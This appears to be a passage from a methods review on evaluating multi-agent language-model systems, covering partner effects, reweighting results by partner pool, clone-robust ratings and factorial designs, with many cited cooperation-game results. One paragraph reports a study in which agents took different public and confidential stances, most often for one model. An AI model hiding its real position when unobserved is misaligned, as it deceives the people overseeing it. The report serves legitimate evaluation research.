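There is some evidence that the advantage of self-play can be small. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards but their own, traditional reinforcement learning agents do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. However, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) teamed one Grok 3 Mini agent with o4-mini agents and found that the mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play averages. Those averages were 14.9 points for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. We would expect this result if self-play gave no special advantage, but the evidence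 is preliminary and comes from one combination of models.

### Reading a full table

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports results for every pairing of five models in a game about shared risk. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with a probability that the researchers varied. Splitting the target equally requires 2 units per player per round.

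The five models were Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each mixed table seated two of them, and the researchers tried every split of the six seats, from one against five to five against one. They ran 150 games per pair and 60 self-play games per model under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of games in which the group reached the target:

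| | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 99 | 73 | 73 | 100 | 89 |
| Gemini | 99 | 100 | 91 | 9 | 100 | 80 |
| GPT | 73 | 91 | 78 | 10 | 95 | 70 |
| Qwen | 73 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 93 | 37 |
| Grok | 100 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 100 | 98 |

Success belongs to the whole group, so the rows and columns are identical and the data can't separate actor effects from partner effects. Koster and colleagues warn that the social relations model is a poor fit for symmetric outcomes like this one. Geneticists who cross every pair of plant or animal lines use a related model that can be cut down to suit the case. It gives each line one general effect and each combination a specific effect:

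y_ij = mean + general_i + general_j + specific_ij

The mean success rate is about 75%. The general effects, in percentage points, are +23 for Grok, +14 for Claude, +5 for Gemini, −5 for GPT and −38 for Qwen. For Gemini with Qwen, adding both effects to the mean gives a predicted success rate of 42%, but the actual rate was 9%. For Grok with Qwen, the predicted rate is 60%, but the actual rate was 93%. With 150 games per pair, the standard error of each observed rate is at most about 4 points, so chance can't account for these 33-point gaps.

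Qwen typically contributes 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Gemini contributes exactly its share, so when the two play together, the pool ends up just short of the target. Grok contributes far more than its share and covers the gap. These outcomes don't show that Gemini and Qwen are incompatible, since neither partner has to treat Qwen in any special way to produce them. The fixed target turns small differences in contributions into success or failure. Huynh and colleagues calculated that changing Qwen's last-round zeros to 2s, with every other move as recorded, would have brought 92% of the failed mixed tables that included Qwen up to the target.

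Self-play results can hide differences in how well models work with other models. Claude, Gemini and Grok all succeed every time with their own copies, but their success rates with Qwen are 73%, 9% and 93%.

Contributions suit the social relations model better than success does, because each agent makes its own. But the paper's matrix of contributions lists only the difference between the two models at a table. Grok contributed 8.4 units more per seat than Qwen and 14.8 more than GPT. This difference combines Grok's own generosity with its effect on its partner. Other figures in the paper help separate the two. GPT contributed 10.5 units when it sat with five Grok agents and 19.1 with five agents of another model. Gemini and Claude also contributed less than an equal share when they sat with Grok, partly because they stop once the pool is full and Grok fills it early. Qwen did not cut back.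 So Grok has a high actor effect and, with most models, a negative partner effect. This combination is the opposite of the generalized reciprocity in the worked example.

If every match-up in a round-robin gives the same result, there is no variation to split into actor, partner and pair effects. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in every possible match-up and found that all of them defected throughout in one-shot social dilemmas, so every effect on cooperation was about zero. The models may still differ in games that give them more reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* found much more cooperation after adding mechanisms such as binding contracts.

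### Unequal roles and missing pairings

Many interactions have distinct roles, such as buyer and seller or first and second mover. A model may be a tough seller and a soft buyer, so the analysis needs to estimate separate effects for each role, and every model must play both roles against every other. For six models, that means 36 ordered pairings, including self-play, instead of 21. If models never switch roles, as when some only judge and others only compete, generalized reciprocity has no meaning because no model has both an actor effect and a partner effect.

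Which model's trait counts as the actor effect depends on whose behavior the table records. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) had one model, the convincer, try to change the beliefs of another, the skeptic. The outcome is the change in the skeptic's belief, so the skeptic's openness is the actor effect and the convincer's persuasiveness is the partner effect, even though the convincer does most of the talking. Many convincers easily swayed Phi-3, while some other skeptics hardly changed their beliefs for anyone. Two models rarely persuaded each other equally. This can happen without any effect specific to the pair, because a model that yields to everybody will be persuaded by a model that yields to nobody but won't persuade it in return.

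Some studies have two roles but put the same model in both. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) staged workplace debates in which one agent had a reason to please the other, such as a past favor, and compared that agent's public and confidential stances. In one condition, the two stances differed 92% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. But each model debated a copy of itself, so the gap between the models may be partly due to how their counterparts argued. Fully separating the agent's effect from the counterpart's would take all 100 ordered pairings of the study's ten models. Giving all ten the same counterpart would take only ten pairings and would remove this confounding, but the results would then be specific to that counterpart.

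A *block design* divides the agents into two sets, and each agent meets everyone in the other set but nobody in its own. The speed-dating sessions worked this way, with 551 students forming 4,184 pairs of one man and one woman. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) used a similar arrangement in one condition of a tournament, where players faced only opponents from outside their own group. Block designs suit deployments that have natural sides, such as a company's purchasing agents and its suppliers' sales agents, but they make it hard to compare the two sets. If women rate only men, men rate only women, and women give higher ratings, women may be more generous raters or men may be more likable, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings.

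An evaluator can also save money by skipping some pairings, but the remaining ones must connect all the models through shared partners. If A and B play only each other, and so do C and D, the evaluator can't compare A with C. Even in a connected design, predicting the result of a skipped pairing means assuming that it has no pair effect. If Huynh and colleagues had skipped Gemini with Qwen, fitting the general effects to the rest of their table would have predicted a success rate of about 58% for that pair. The actual rate was 9%.

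### Groups larger than two

In a larger group, an agent's behavior may depend on each of its partners and on combinations of them. Gin and colleagues extend the model to sum the agent's own actor effect, the partner effects of everyone else and a separate effect for every possible subgroup of the others. In a group of six, each agent has five partners, who can form 31 subgroups. Gin and colleagues suggest that the effects of single partners, and possibly of pairs, may be enough in practice.

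The number of possible groups grows quickly as well. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations, ignoring who sits where. Huynh and colleagues covered 55 of these, none with more than two models. Even in these groups, the effect of adding a Qwen agent depended on the other agents, so partner effects don't simply add up. Six Gemini agents always reached the target. Replacing one of them with Qwen cut the success rate to 37%, and replacing two cut it to zero. Among Claude agents, the first replacement didn't lower the success rate, and the second lowered it by about 7 points.

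When there are too many combinations to test, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in an outcome is due to stable differences between agents. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, did this for influence in networks of 48 agents. Each agent judged whether a medical statement, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", was correct. Over ten rounds, the agent saw a summary of its neighbors' judgments and could revise its own. The researchers ran 32 networks with 20 statements each, for four kinds of population.

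They measured an agent's influence by how far its neighbors moved in the same direction one round after it changed its belief. To allow for movement that would have happened anyway, they subtracted the result for randomly rewired networks. In the terms of the social relations model, this is an attempt to measure a partner effect. They then split the variance in influence among agents, networks, statements and a residual.

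| Population | Share of variance in influence due to the agent |
|---|---|
| One model, one role | 0% |
| One model, random roles | 0.8% |
| General and specialist models, random roles | 5.8% |
| General and specialist models, matching roles | 3.0% |

Some agents were consistently more influential than others, mainly in populations that mixed different models. Giving copies of one model different job titles, such as "mathematician" or "chemist", made little difference. Even the highest share is small, so knowing which agent spoke up would do little to predict how its neighbors reacted on a given occasion. A small share can still matter over many occasions, because the noise averages out and leaves the consistent difference.

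These shares can't be attributed to model identity alone, because an "agent" in this analysis is one position in one network, with the same model, role and neighbors for all 20 statements. The zero in the uniform population is only weak evidence that position alone matters little, because agents there started out in complete agreement and hardly changed their beliefs, so there was little influence to measure. The analysis also has no term for how easily the neighbors change their minds, or for particular pairs, so an agent with impressionable neighbors could look influential. Savcisens and colleagues describe their measure as one of association, not causation. Shuffling the models among the positions of the same network and repeating the runs would separate a model's influence from that of its position.

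## How the choice of partners changes the verdict on a model

In the round-robin example, model A cooperates 60% of the time and model B 50%, so A looks more cooperative. Those averages give A, B and C equal weight as partners. Suppose the models are deployed in a market where 80% of the agents they meet run on C, 10% on A and 10% on B. A's average falls to 35.5% and B's to 39.5%, so B is now the more cooperative model, although neither model treats any partner differently than before.

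### Reweighting a results table

To get these figures, multiply each cell in a model's row by that partner's share of the pool and add up the results:

average_i = w_1·y_i1 + w_2·y_i2 + … + w_n·y_in

Here y_ij is how often model *i* cooperates with partner *j*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The weighted average for A is 0.1·95 + 0.1·60 + 0.8·25 = 35.5, and for B it is 0.1·65 + 0.1·50 + 0.8·35 = 39.5.

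Only pair effects can reverse a ranking in this way. Without them, changing the partners' weights would raise or lower every model's average by the same amount. A loses its lead because it cooperates more than B does with two of the partners but 10 points less than B does with C. If A and B have equal shares of the pool, A stays ahead until C's share reaches two thirds.

Reweighting assumes that each cell would stay the same in the new pool. That assumption could fail if agents remember earlier matches, since A might give up on strangers after enough bad experiences with C. The formula also assumes that all models draw partners at random from the same pool, whereas agents in a real market may seek out some partners and avoid others. And reweighting can't cover a partner that nobody has tested.

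Reversals like this happen with real models. Huynh and colleagues also ran their shared-risk game with one model and five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite put in 13.8 units per game and Claude Haiku 4.5 put in 7.8. When the partners always contributed the maximum, Gemini put in 10.9 and Claude 15.3.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, but that every pairing with a small 8-billion-parameter model ended in mutual defection. (Both patterns were weaker when the models reasoned step by step.) An evaluator could therefore report almost any cooperation rate for the larger models by changing the small model's share of the pool of partners.

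Measures of skill also depend on the choice of partners. In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. According to *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models but only 37% against copies of itself. Gemma3-12B won 90% against copies of itself. This doesn't show that Gemma is the better werewolf, because its opponents were also Gemma and may have been easy to fool.

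### A ranking that mixes two pools

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition. But in ten games that measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

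Affonso names the developer as the main predictor of cooperation and also finds large shifts between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3.

These models faced different sets of partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials per cell. Nine frontier models, which cost far more to run, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per cell. The headline range therefore compares Opus, which played only fixed strategies, with GPT-5 Nano, which also played 16 language models, including itself.

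The fixed strategies were probably easier to cooperate with than the cheaper models. Affonso used 13 of them in the prisoner's dilemma, and most keep cooperating with anyone who does the same. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Opus cooperated in every opening round, so its games against strategies of this kind began with both sides cooperating. By contrast, five of the 16 cheaper models cooperated less than 20% of the time on average.

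Opus's partners cooperated in about 72% of the rounds before the last, Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50% and GPT-5 Nano's in 31%. The models caused some of this difference themselves, because tit-for-tat defects against a defector. But partners' cooperation also differed between two models that cooperated at similar rates. GPT-5.3, which met only fixed strategies, cooperated 23% of the time, and its partners cooperated 53% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which met both fixed strategies and other language models, cooperated 28.5% of the time, but its partners cooperated only 39% of the time.

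### What survives a change of partners

Affonso reports how often each model cooperated just after its partner had cooperated, and how often just after its partner had defected. From these two rates we can estimate what a model would do in a different pool. If partners cooperate in a share *q* of rounds, then

cooperation ≈ q · (rate after cooperation) + (1 − q) · (rate after defection)

The last two columns of this table show the formula's results for a friendly pool (*q* = 0.8) and a hostile one (*q* = 0.1). All figures are percentages.

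| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Friendly pool | Hostile pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 75 | 13 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 57 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 56 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 43 | 27 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 16 | 21 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |

GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates in either pool, so that part of the finding holds. Opus also stays ahead of it, although the gap shrinks from 73 points to 12. But Opus's top rank depends on its partners. In the hostile pool it falls behind GPT-4o Mini, Ministral and even LLaMA, which has one of the lowest rates in Affonso's ranking. Opus and Ministral would tie if partners cooperated about 31% of the time.

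The 30-point gap between the Haiku models and the larger Claude models may also come partly from their partners, because the Haiku models played other language models and the larger Claude models did not. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. If Haiku 4.5's partners had cooperated 72% of the time, as Opus's did, the formula gives 51% for Haiku and 68% for Opus. Partners may account for nearly half of the gap between these two models.

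The evidence that the developer matters most is weak. Affonso relied on summary statistics for each developer and did not formally test the differences. Among the 16 models that played each other, the developer accounts for about 26% of the variance in cooperation rates, which is less than the 40% that random groups of the same sizes would account for on average. The claim has more support among the frontier models, where all four Claude models cooperated more (69% to 71.5%) than the five from OpenAI and Google (23% to 56%) when facing the same kind of pool of partners.

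The shifts between generations are better supported, because the cross-play group included the models at both ends of each trend. GPT-4o Mini is much more cooperative than GPT-5 Nano whether a partner has cooperated or defected, so OpenAI's decline in cooperation should appear in any pool. Google's rise depends on cooperative partners. Gemini 3 Flash cooperates far more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash after a partner cooperates (83.6% against 12.5%), but less often after a partner defects (0.3% against 6.1%). In the hostile pool, Gemini 3 Flash would cooperate 9% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 7%.

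Even within the cross-play group, the models' partner pools may not have matched exactly. The number of cooperation trials per model ranges from 262 to 616, although the design called for equal coverage. Affonso released the data, so someone could check which pairings are missing.

The formula is approximate. It accounts for only the previous move and ignores the round number, even though Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. It also treats *q* as fixed, although a model that defects will soon have less cooperative partners. The response rates come from the original pools, where many of the rounds that follow a defection are probably from matches against habitual defectors. The 4.5% may therefore describe how Opus treats a partner that keeps defecting rather than how it reacts to a single defection by a usually cooperative one.

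A fuller record of a model's responses would remove some of these limits. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write a strategy in plain language and then turn it into code. Running the code on every possible history of opponents' moves would show how the strategy responds to any opponent in that game. But a model may not follow the same strategy when it plays move by move.

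### Partners held back for the test

Developers can tune an agent to the partners they know about, so a good score with familiar partners may not carry over to new ones. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, addressed this by reserving some partners for testing, as researchers reserve test images when they train an image classifier.

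The Melting Pot test suite distinguishes *focal* agents, which are under test, from *background* agents. The designers train the background agents in advance, and the focal agents never train with them. A test scenario combines a setting with a background population. In one setting, agents harvest apples from patches that stop regrowing once an agent picks the last apple. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. Every entrant faces the same background population.

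In the two main kinds of scenario, the focal agents are either the majority (*resident* mode) or the minority (*visitor* mode). Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for both with the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. They found that agents trained to maximize the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximize their own reward.

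The successor suite, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), has more than 250 scenarios. Both versions recommend also measuring the background agents' rewards, to see whether the newcomers do well at others' expense. In the social relations model, the newcomers' effect on the background agents' rewards is a partner effect.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models through a contest with 25 teams. The agents haggled over fruit, organized strikes and negotiated alliances between villages, with background partners that ranged from naive altruists to stubborn holdouts. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the software around it, so the contest compared harnesses rather than models.

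Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation, which Smith and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting. The final scenarios had new places, times and group sizes as well as new partners, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the partners alone.

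Newer models do well with unfamiliar partners in games where everyone has the same goal. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play cooperative games, and programs by different models mostly worked well together. The best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. In the card game Hanabi, Fable's program scored 19.3 points with two outside bots, about the same as a specialist Hanabi agent (19.7). Some mixed pairings still scored below self-play. These results provide little evidence about games like the prisoner's dilemma, where partners' interests conflict.

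### Near-copies in the pool

A pool can also become lopsided by accident. Developers release models in families, so an evaluator who includes every available model may end up with several that behave almost identically. In the worked example, each extra copy of C narrows A's lead over B. With four copies of C in an equally weighted pool, A and B tie at 42.5%, and a fifth copy puts B ahead.

Affonso's pools contain near-copies of both models and strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each appear twice in the cross-play group, once with extended thinking and once without, and the response rates of the two Haiku versions differ by less than two points. One of the fixed strategies, "mirror", copies the opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does after the opening round.

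Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with three agents that work like rock, paper and scissors. Agent A nearly always beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so on average none is better than the others. Adding a second copy of C makes B look best, because B now has two opponents it can beat, and makes A look worst. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, have the same flaw.

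The proposed remedy, *Nash averaging*, gets the weights from an imaginary contest in which two players each choose a mixture of agents and try to beat the other's mixture. The method uses an equilibrium, a pair of mixtures where neither player can do better by changing only their own. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. In the example, A and B each get a weight of 1/3 and the two copies of C get 1/6 each, so all the agents tie again.

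Nash averaging is designed for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which doesn't describe cooperation. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that earlier extensions to other games don't guarantee that adding copies of a model leaves the ratings unchanged, and offers a method that does. According to *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), the guarantees for exact copies fail when the copies differ even slightly. That paper and *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) develop weights that change smoothly with similarity, so that near-copies share weight. An evaluator could measure similarity by response rates, and the two Haiku versions would then together count for little more than one model.

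*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues against discounting copies of test tasks, because a method that ignores copies leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. The objection is even stronger for partners, because a deployed population may actually contain many copies of one model. If 80% of the agents in a market run on C, counting C once misrepresents that market. Discounting makes sense when the copies are in the pool only because they were easy to include.

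### Weights that match deployment

For a deployment decision, it is best to weight each type of partner by its share of the partners the model will meet. How well anyone can know these shares depends on who controls the partners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an organization that runs all the agents can simulate them faithfully, while agents that belong to other organizations are opaque. In open environments, the possible partners are unlimited and keep changing, so evaluations based on past data can become outdated. For example, if a supplier replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a fairly cooperative partner would become one that almost always defects.

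The pool may also change in response to the results, as people copy whichever agents earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues allow for this by scoring models against an evolved population as well as an even mix. Huynh and colleagues simulated a similar process with the payoffs from their mixed tables. In a population of six agents, the process favored Qwen3-235B, which tends to contribute less than the other agents at its table. In a population of 30, it favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, except when the risk of losing everything was low. Removing one of the candidates could also change the winner, so a forecast of the future pool depends on which models it starts with.

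Evaluators who can't predict the pool can still publish the whole table so others can apply their own weights. They can also report how far the shares would have to move to change a ranking, such as the two-thirds share for C in the worked example. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. C cooperates at most 20% of the time with any partner, while A cooperates at least 25% of the time and B at least 35%, so C is the least cooperative of the three in any mixture of these partners.

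## Factorial designs that cross model, persona and environment

The comparisons so far treated each model as a single type of agent. In practice, one company may instruct a model to be courteous while another instructs the same model to win by any means, and they may run it under different rules. In a *factorial design*, an evaluator runs every combination of the chosen levels of two or more factors to estimate how much each factor matters and whether its effect depends on the others.

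### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models play a game in which they can betray a partner. An evaluator runs each model with a neutral persona and with an aggressive one, always against the same partners. These betrayal rates, in percent, are invented:

| | Neutral persona | Aggressive persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Model Y | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Average | 15 | 45 | 30 |

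The *main effect* of a factor is the difference it makes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. The main effect of persona is 45 − 15 = 30 points, and the main effect of model is 35 − 25 = 10 points. The interaction effect is

(60 − 10) − (30 − 20) = 40

because the aggressive persona adds 50 points to Y's betrayal rate but only 10 to X's.

With the aggressive persona, Y betrays its partners twice as often as X. But if the evaluator had run only aggressive X and neutral Y, X would have betrayed three times as often as Y and looked like the worse model. Because model and persona varied together, more runs of the same two combinations would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. An evaluator could make this mistake by running each model with whatever prompt its developer recommends.

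Crossing the factors also uses runs efficiently. With 20 runs in each of four cells, all 80 count toward the main effects of both persona and model.

### When a main effect is worth reporting

The aggressive persona makes both models worse, so the average persona effect of 30 points at least has the right sign for each. That makes it a useful summary, even though neither model shows an effect of exactly that size.

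The 10-point effect of model is more misleading. Y betrays 10 points less often than X with one persona and 30 points more often with the aggressive persona, so the average describes neither case. The average is useful for comparing the models if the two personas will be used equally often. If a share *p* of deployments use the aggressive persona, Y's betrayal rate exceeds X's by 40*p* − 10 points, which makes Y the safer choice when *p* is below a quarter.

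A persona's main effect, which is averaged over models, can hide opposite effects on individual models. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a "thoughtful skeptic" and counted how often they hedged, meaning they softened a claim with a word like "perhaps". The role made a Llama model hedge 15 to 17 points less often and a Qwen model 13 to 14 points more often, so averaged over the two it has almost no effect.

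In other experiments, main effects are a fair summary. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) crossed a model's political persona with the user's identity and opinion. Persona alone explained 24.9% of the variance in the positions DeepSeek-V3.1 took, while every interaction explained less than 3% in all the models tested. An evaluator can't know in advance whether interactions will be small, so it is safest to publish the results for each cell along with the averages.

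### Which factor matters more?

Researchers often summarize a factorial experiment by the share of variance each factor explains. These shares depend heavily on the outcome measured and the levels chosen for each factor.

In *Stable Personas* (2026), persona explained about 90% of the variance in how strongly an agent expressed its persona, and model explained at most 2.6%. It is unsurprising that persona dominated this outcome, since the conditions ranged from explicit personas to none at all.

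Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated a social network whose personas came from Moltbook, a real forum for AI agents, and rotated the models among the personas from run to run. They measured how many comments each agent's posts received from other agents. The same persona drew 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b ran it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. Model explained 10.2% of the variance and persona 8.6% in networks with two models, compared with 31.7% and 5.6% in networks with four.

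Because of the rotation, a lucky draw of personas is unlikely to explain gpt-oss's popularity. The growth in the share attributed to model is harder to interpret, because the four-model networks also had 40 agents instead of 20 and left out one of the study's five models. Whether model or persona has the larger share also depends on which models take part. When Roytburg and Ippolito dropped every two-model run that included Magistral, the share attributed to model rose to 25.2%. When they dropped the runs with GLM-4 instead, it fell to 2.3%, below persona's 13.3%.

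The claim that "model matters more than persona" is about the particular models and personas tested. An effect in the outcome's own units, such as 2.6 fewer comments per post, is easier to apply to another setting because it doesn't depend on how much everything else in the experiment varied.

### What a full crossing costs

Six models with three personas each make 18 agent types. If every type meets every other and itself, that is 18 × 19 / 2 = 171 pairings. With four environments and 20 repeats, the evaluator needs

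171 × 4 × 20 = 13,680 runs

which is feasible for short games and expensive for simulations that last days.

Some factorial designs can reuse the same outputs across several combinations. *EO-Agents* (2026) tested a system in which one agent selects promising pairs of datasets, another writes research hypotheses about them and a third judges the hypotheses. The researchers assigned GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each role in all eight combinations, because a high score from a single combination might reflect a good writer or a lenient judge. The judge comes last and can't affect what it reads, so four sets of 40 hypotheses, each scored by both judges, covered all eight combinations. Outputs can't be reused this way when agents respond to each other.

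A *fractional design* saves money by running only some of the combinations, chosen so that each factor's levels still appear equally often with those of every other factor. Suppose the evaluator adds an environment factor to the betrayal example: either the game keeps a public record of past betrayals or it doesn't. Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations. Here is half of them, on the assumption that the record has no effect whatsoever:

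| Model | Persona | Environment | Betrayal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Neutral | Public record | 20 |
| Y | Neutral | No record | 10 |
| X | Aggressive | No record | 30 |
| Y | Aggressive | Public record | 60 |

The average is 40% with a record and 20% without one. An evaluator would conclude that public records raise betrayal by 20 points, when in fact they do nothing. The record is present exactly when the model and persona are X and neutral or Y and aggressive, and those are the two combinations that the interaction effect pushes up. In this design,

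apparent environment effect = true environment effect + half the model-by-persona interaction

and no analysis of these four cells can pull the two terms apart. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. The same thing happens to the other factors: the model effect is aliased with the persona-by-environment interaction, and the persona effect with the model-by-environment interaction. The estimates of 10 and 30 points are right here only because the environment does nothing.

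Running the other four combinations would resolve the ambiguity, because they would show an apparent environment effect of −20 points. Fractional designs therefore work well as a first screen, with the other half left for a follow-up if needed. They also separate effects better when there are more factors. With five two-level factors, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations keeps all main effects and two-factor interactions separate, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

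Researchers also leave out combinations without following a formal scheme, and it then takes some care to work out which comparisons are still possible. Zheng and colleagues' study of talking and non-talking copies varied three factors: whether the agents received no briefing, the same briefing or two opposed ones; whether they talked for 30 rounds or not at all; and whether the network was open or split into two separate groups. Crossing these factors fully would give 12 cells. The study ran five of them, plus a control in which agents wrote alone. Four of the five form a complete two-by-two design that crosses briefing (opposed or none) with conversation (present or absent), so they can show whether opposed briefings change the effect of talking. The effect of the open network cannot be isolated, because the only open condition also gave everyone the same briefing.

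### Why interactions need more data

In a two-by-two design with *n* runs split equally among the four cells, a main effect is the difference between two averages of *n*/2 runs each. Its standard error is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between runs of the same cell. An interaction effect is the difference between two differences, calculated from four averages of *n*/4 runs each, so its standard error is 4σ/√n, twice as large.

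Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) uses half the size as a reasonable guess. An interaction half as large as the main effect, with twice the standard error, has a quarter of the signal-to-noise ratio. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of runs, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many runs. According to *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a trial needs 664 participants to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations, but 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

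In the betrayal example, the interaction has a standard error of about 19 points with 20 runs per cell. The true interaction of 40 points would barely be detectable, and one of 10 points would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 280 runs per cell.

Testing each model separately doesn't show whether there is an interaction, even if persona has a significant effect on one and not on the other. Suppose aggressive Y had betrayed 45% of the time instead of 60%. With 20 runs per cell, persona's effect on Y (35 points) would be significant and its effect on X (10 points) would not. But the difference between these effects would be 25 points with a standard error of 19, which could easily be chance.

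The coefficients in a regression table also depend on how the software codes the factors. If it treats X with the neutral persona as the baseline, it will print −10 for the effect of model, which is the difference between Y and X with that persona, even though the main effect is +10. If it codes the levels of each factor as −1 and +1, it will print 5 for model and 10 for the interaction. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) points out that the coding also changes how large an interaction looks next to the main effects and which standard errors are bigger, so a claim that an interaction is small is hard to interpret unless the coding is reported.

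### Personas and visible payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) found an extreme interaction between personas and the way payoffs were presented. Four agents represented an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute, without seeing the others' choices. The two-by-two experiment varied whether the agents had personas describing their motives, and whether they saw a table of payoffs for all 16 possible outcomes or had to infer the incentives from a story.

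The outcome is whether the four choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In 41 "green" scenarios, everyone choosing the environmentally friendly option is an equilibrium. In 12 "tragedy" scenarios, everyone choosing the selfish option is. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested four small open models, always with the same model in all four roles, and ran each scenario five times per condition. The table shows the percentage of games that reached an equilibrium:

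| Scenarios | Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Tragedy | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 65 |
| Tragedy | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Qwen2.5-32B | 89 | 75 | 96 | 17 |
| Green | Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 98 | 96 | 53 |
| Green | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93 |
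| Green | Mistral-7B | 100 | 90 | 98 | 50 |

For Qwen2.5-32B in the tragedy scenarios, removing the persona or showing the payoffs alone did not change the equilibrium rate, but doing both raised it by 90 points. The interaction effect is therefore 90 points. Each change has a main effect of 45 points, but this is an average of 0 and 90, and no 45-point change was observed. The model also matters, since the rate stayed at zero for Llama and Mistral throughout.

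Part of this interaction comes from the strict outcome measure. A game counts only if all four agents make the right choice, so small changes in individual choices can go undetected. An appendix breaks the same tragedy games down further and shows that each change had a clear effect on its own for Qwen2.5-32B. With personas and hidden payoffs, 32% of its games had a green outcome. Removing the personas alone cut this to 15%, and showing the payoffs alone cut it to zero.

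Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas stop agents from following their incentives, and that Qwen follows them once the personas are removed and the payoffs are visible. The green scenarios are evidence against the second claim. The incentives there favor the green outcome, so a model that followed visible payoffs should have kept reaching it, but Qwen2.5-32B's equilibrium rate fell to 17%. Perhaps talk of payoffs and strategy makes the model choose the selfish-sounding option, which is wrong in the green scenarios but correct in the other set.

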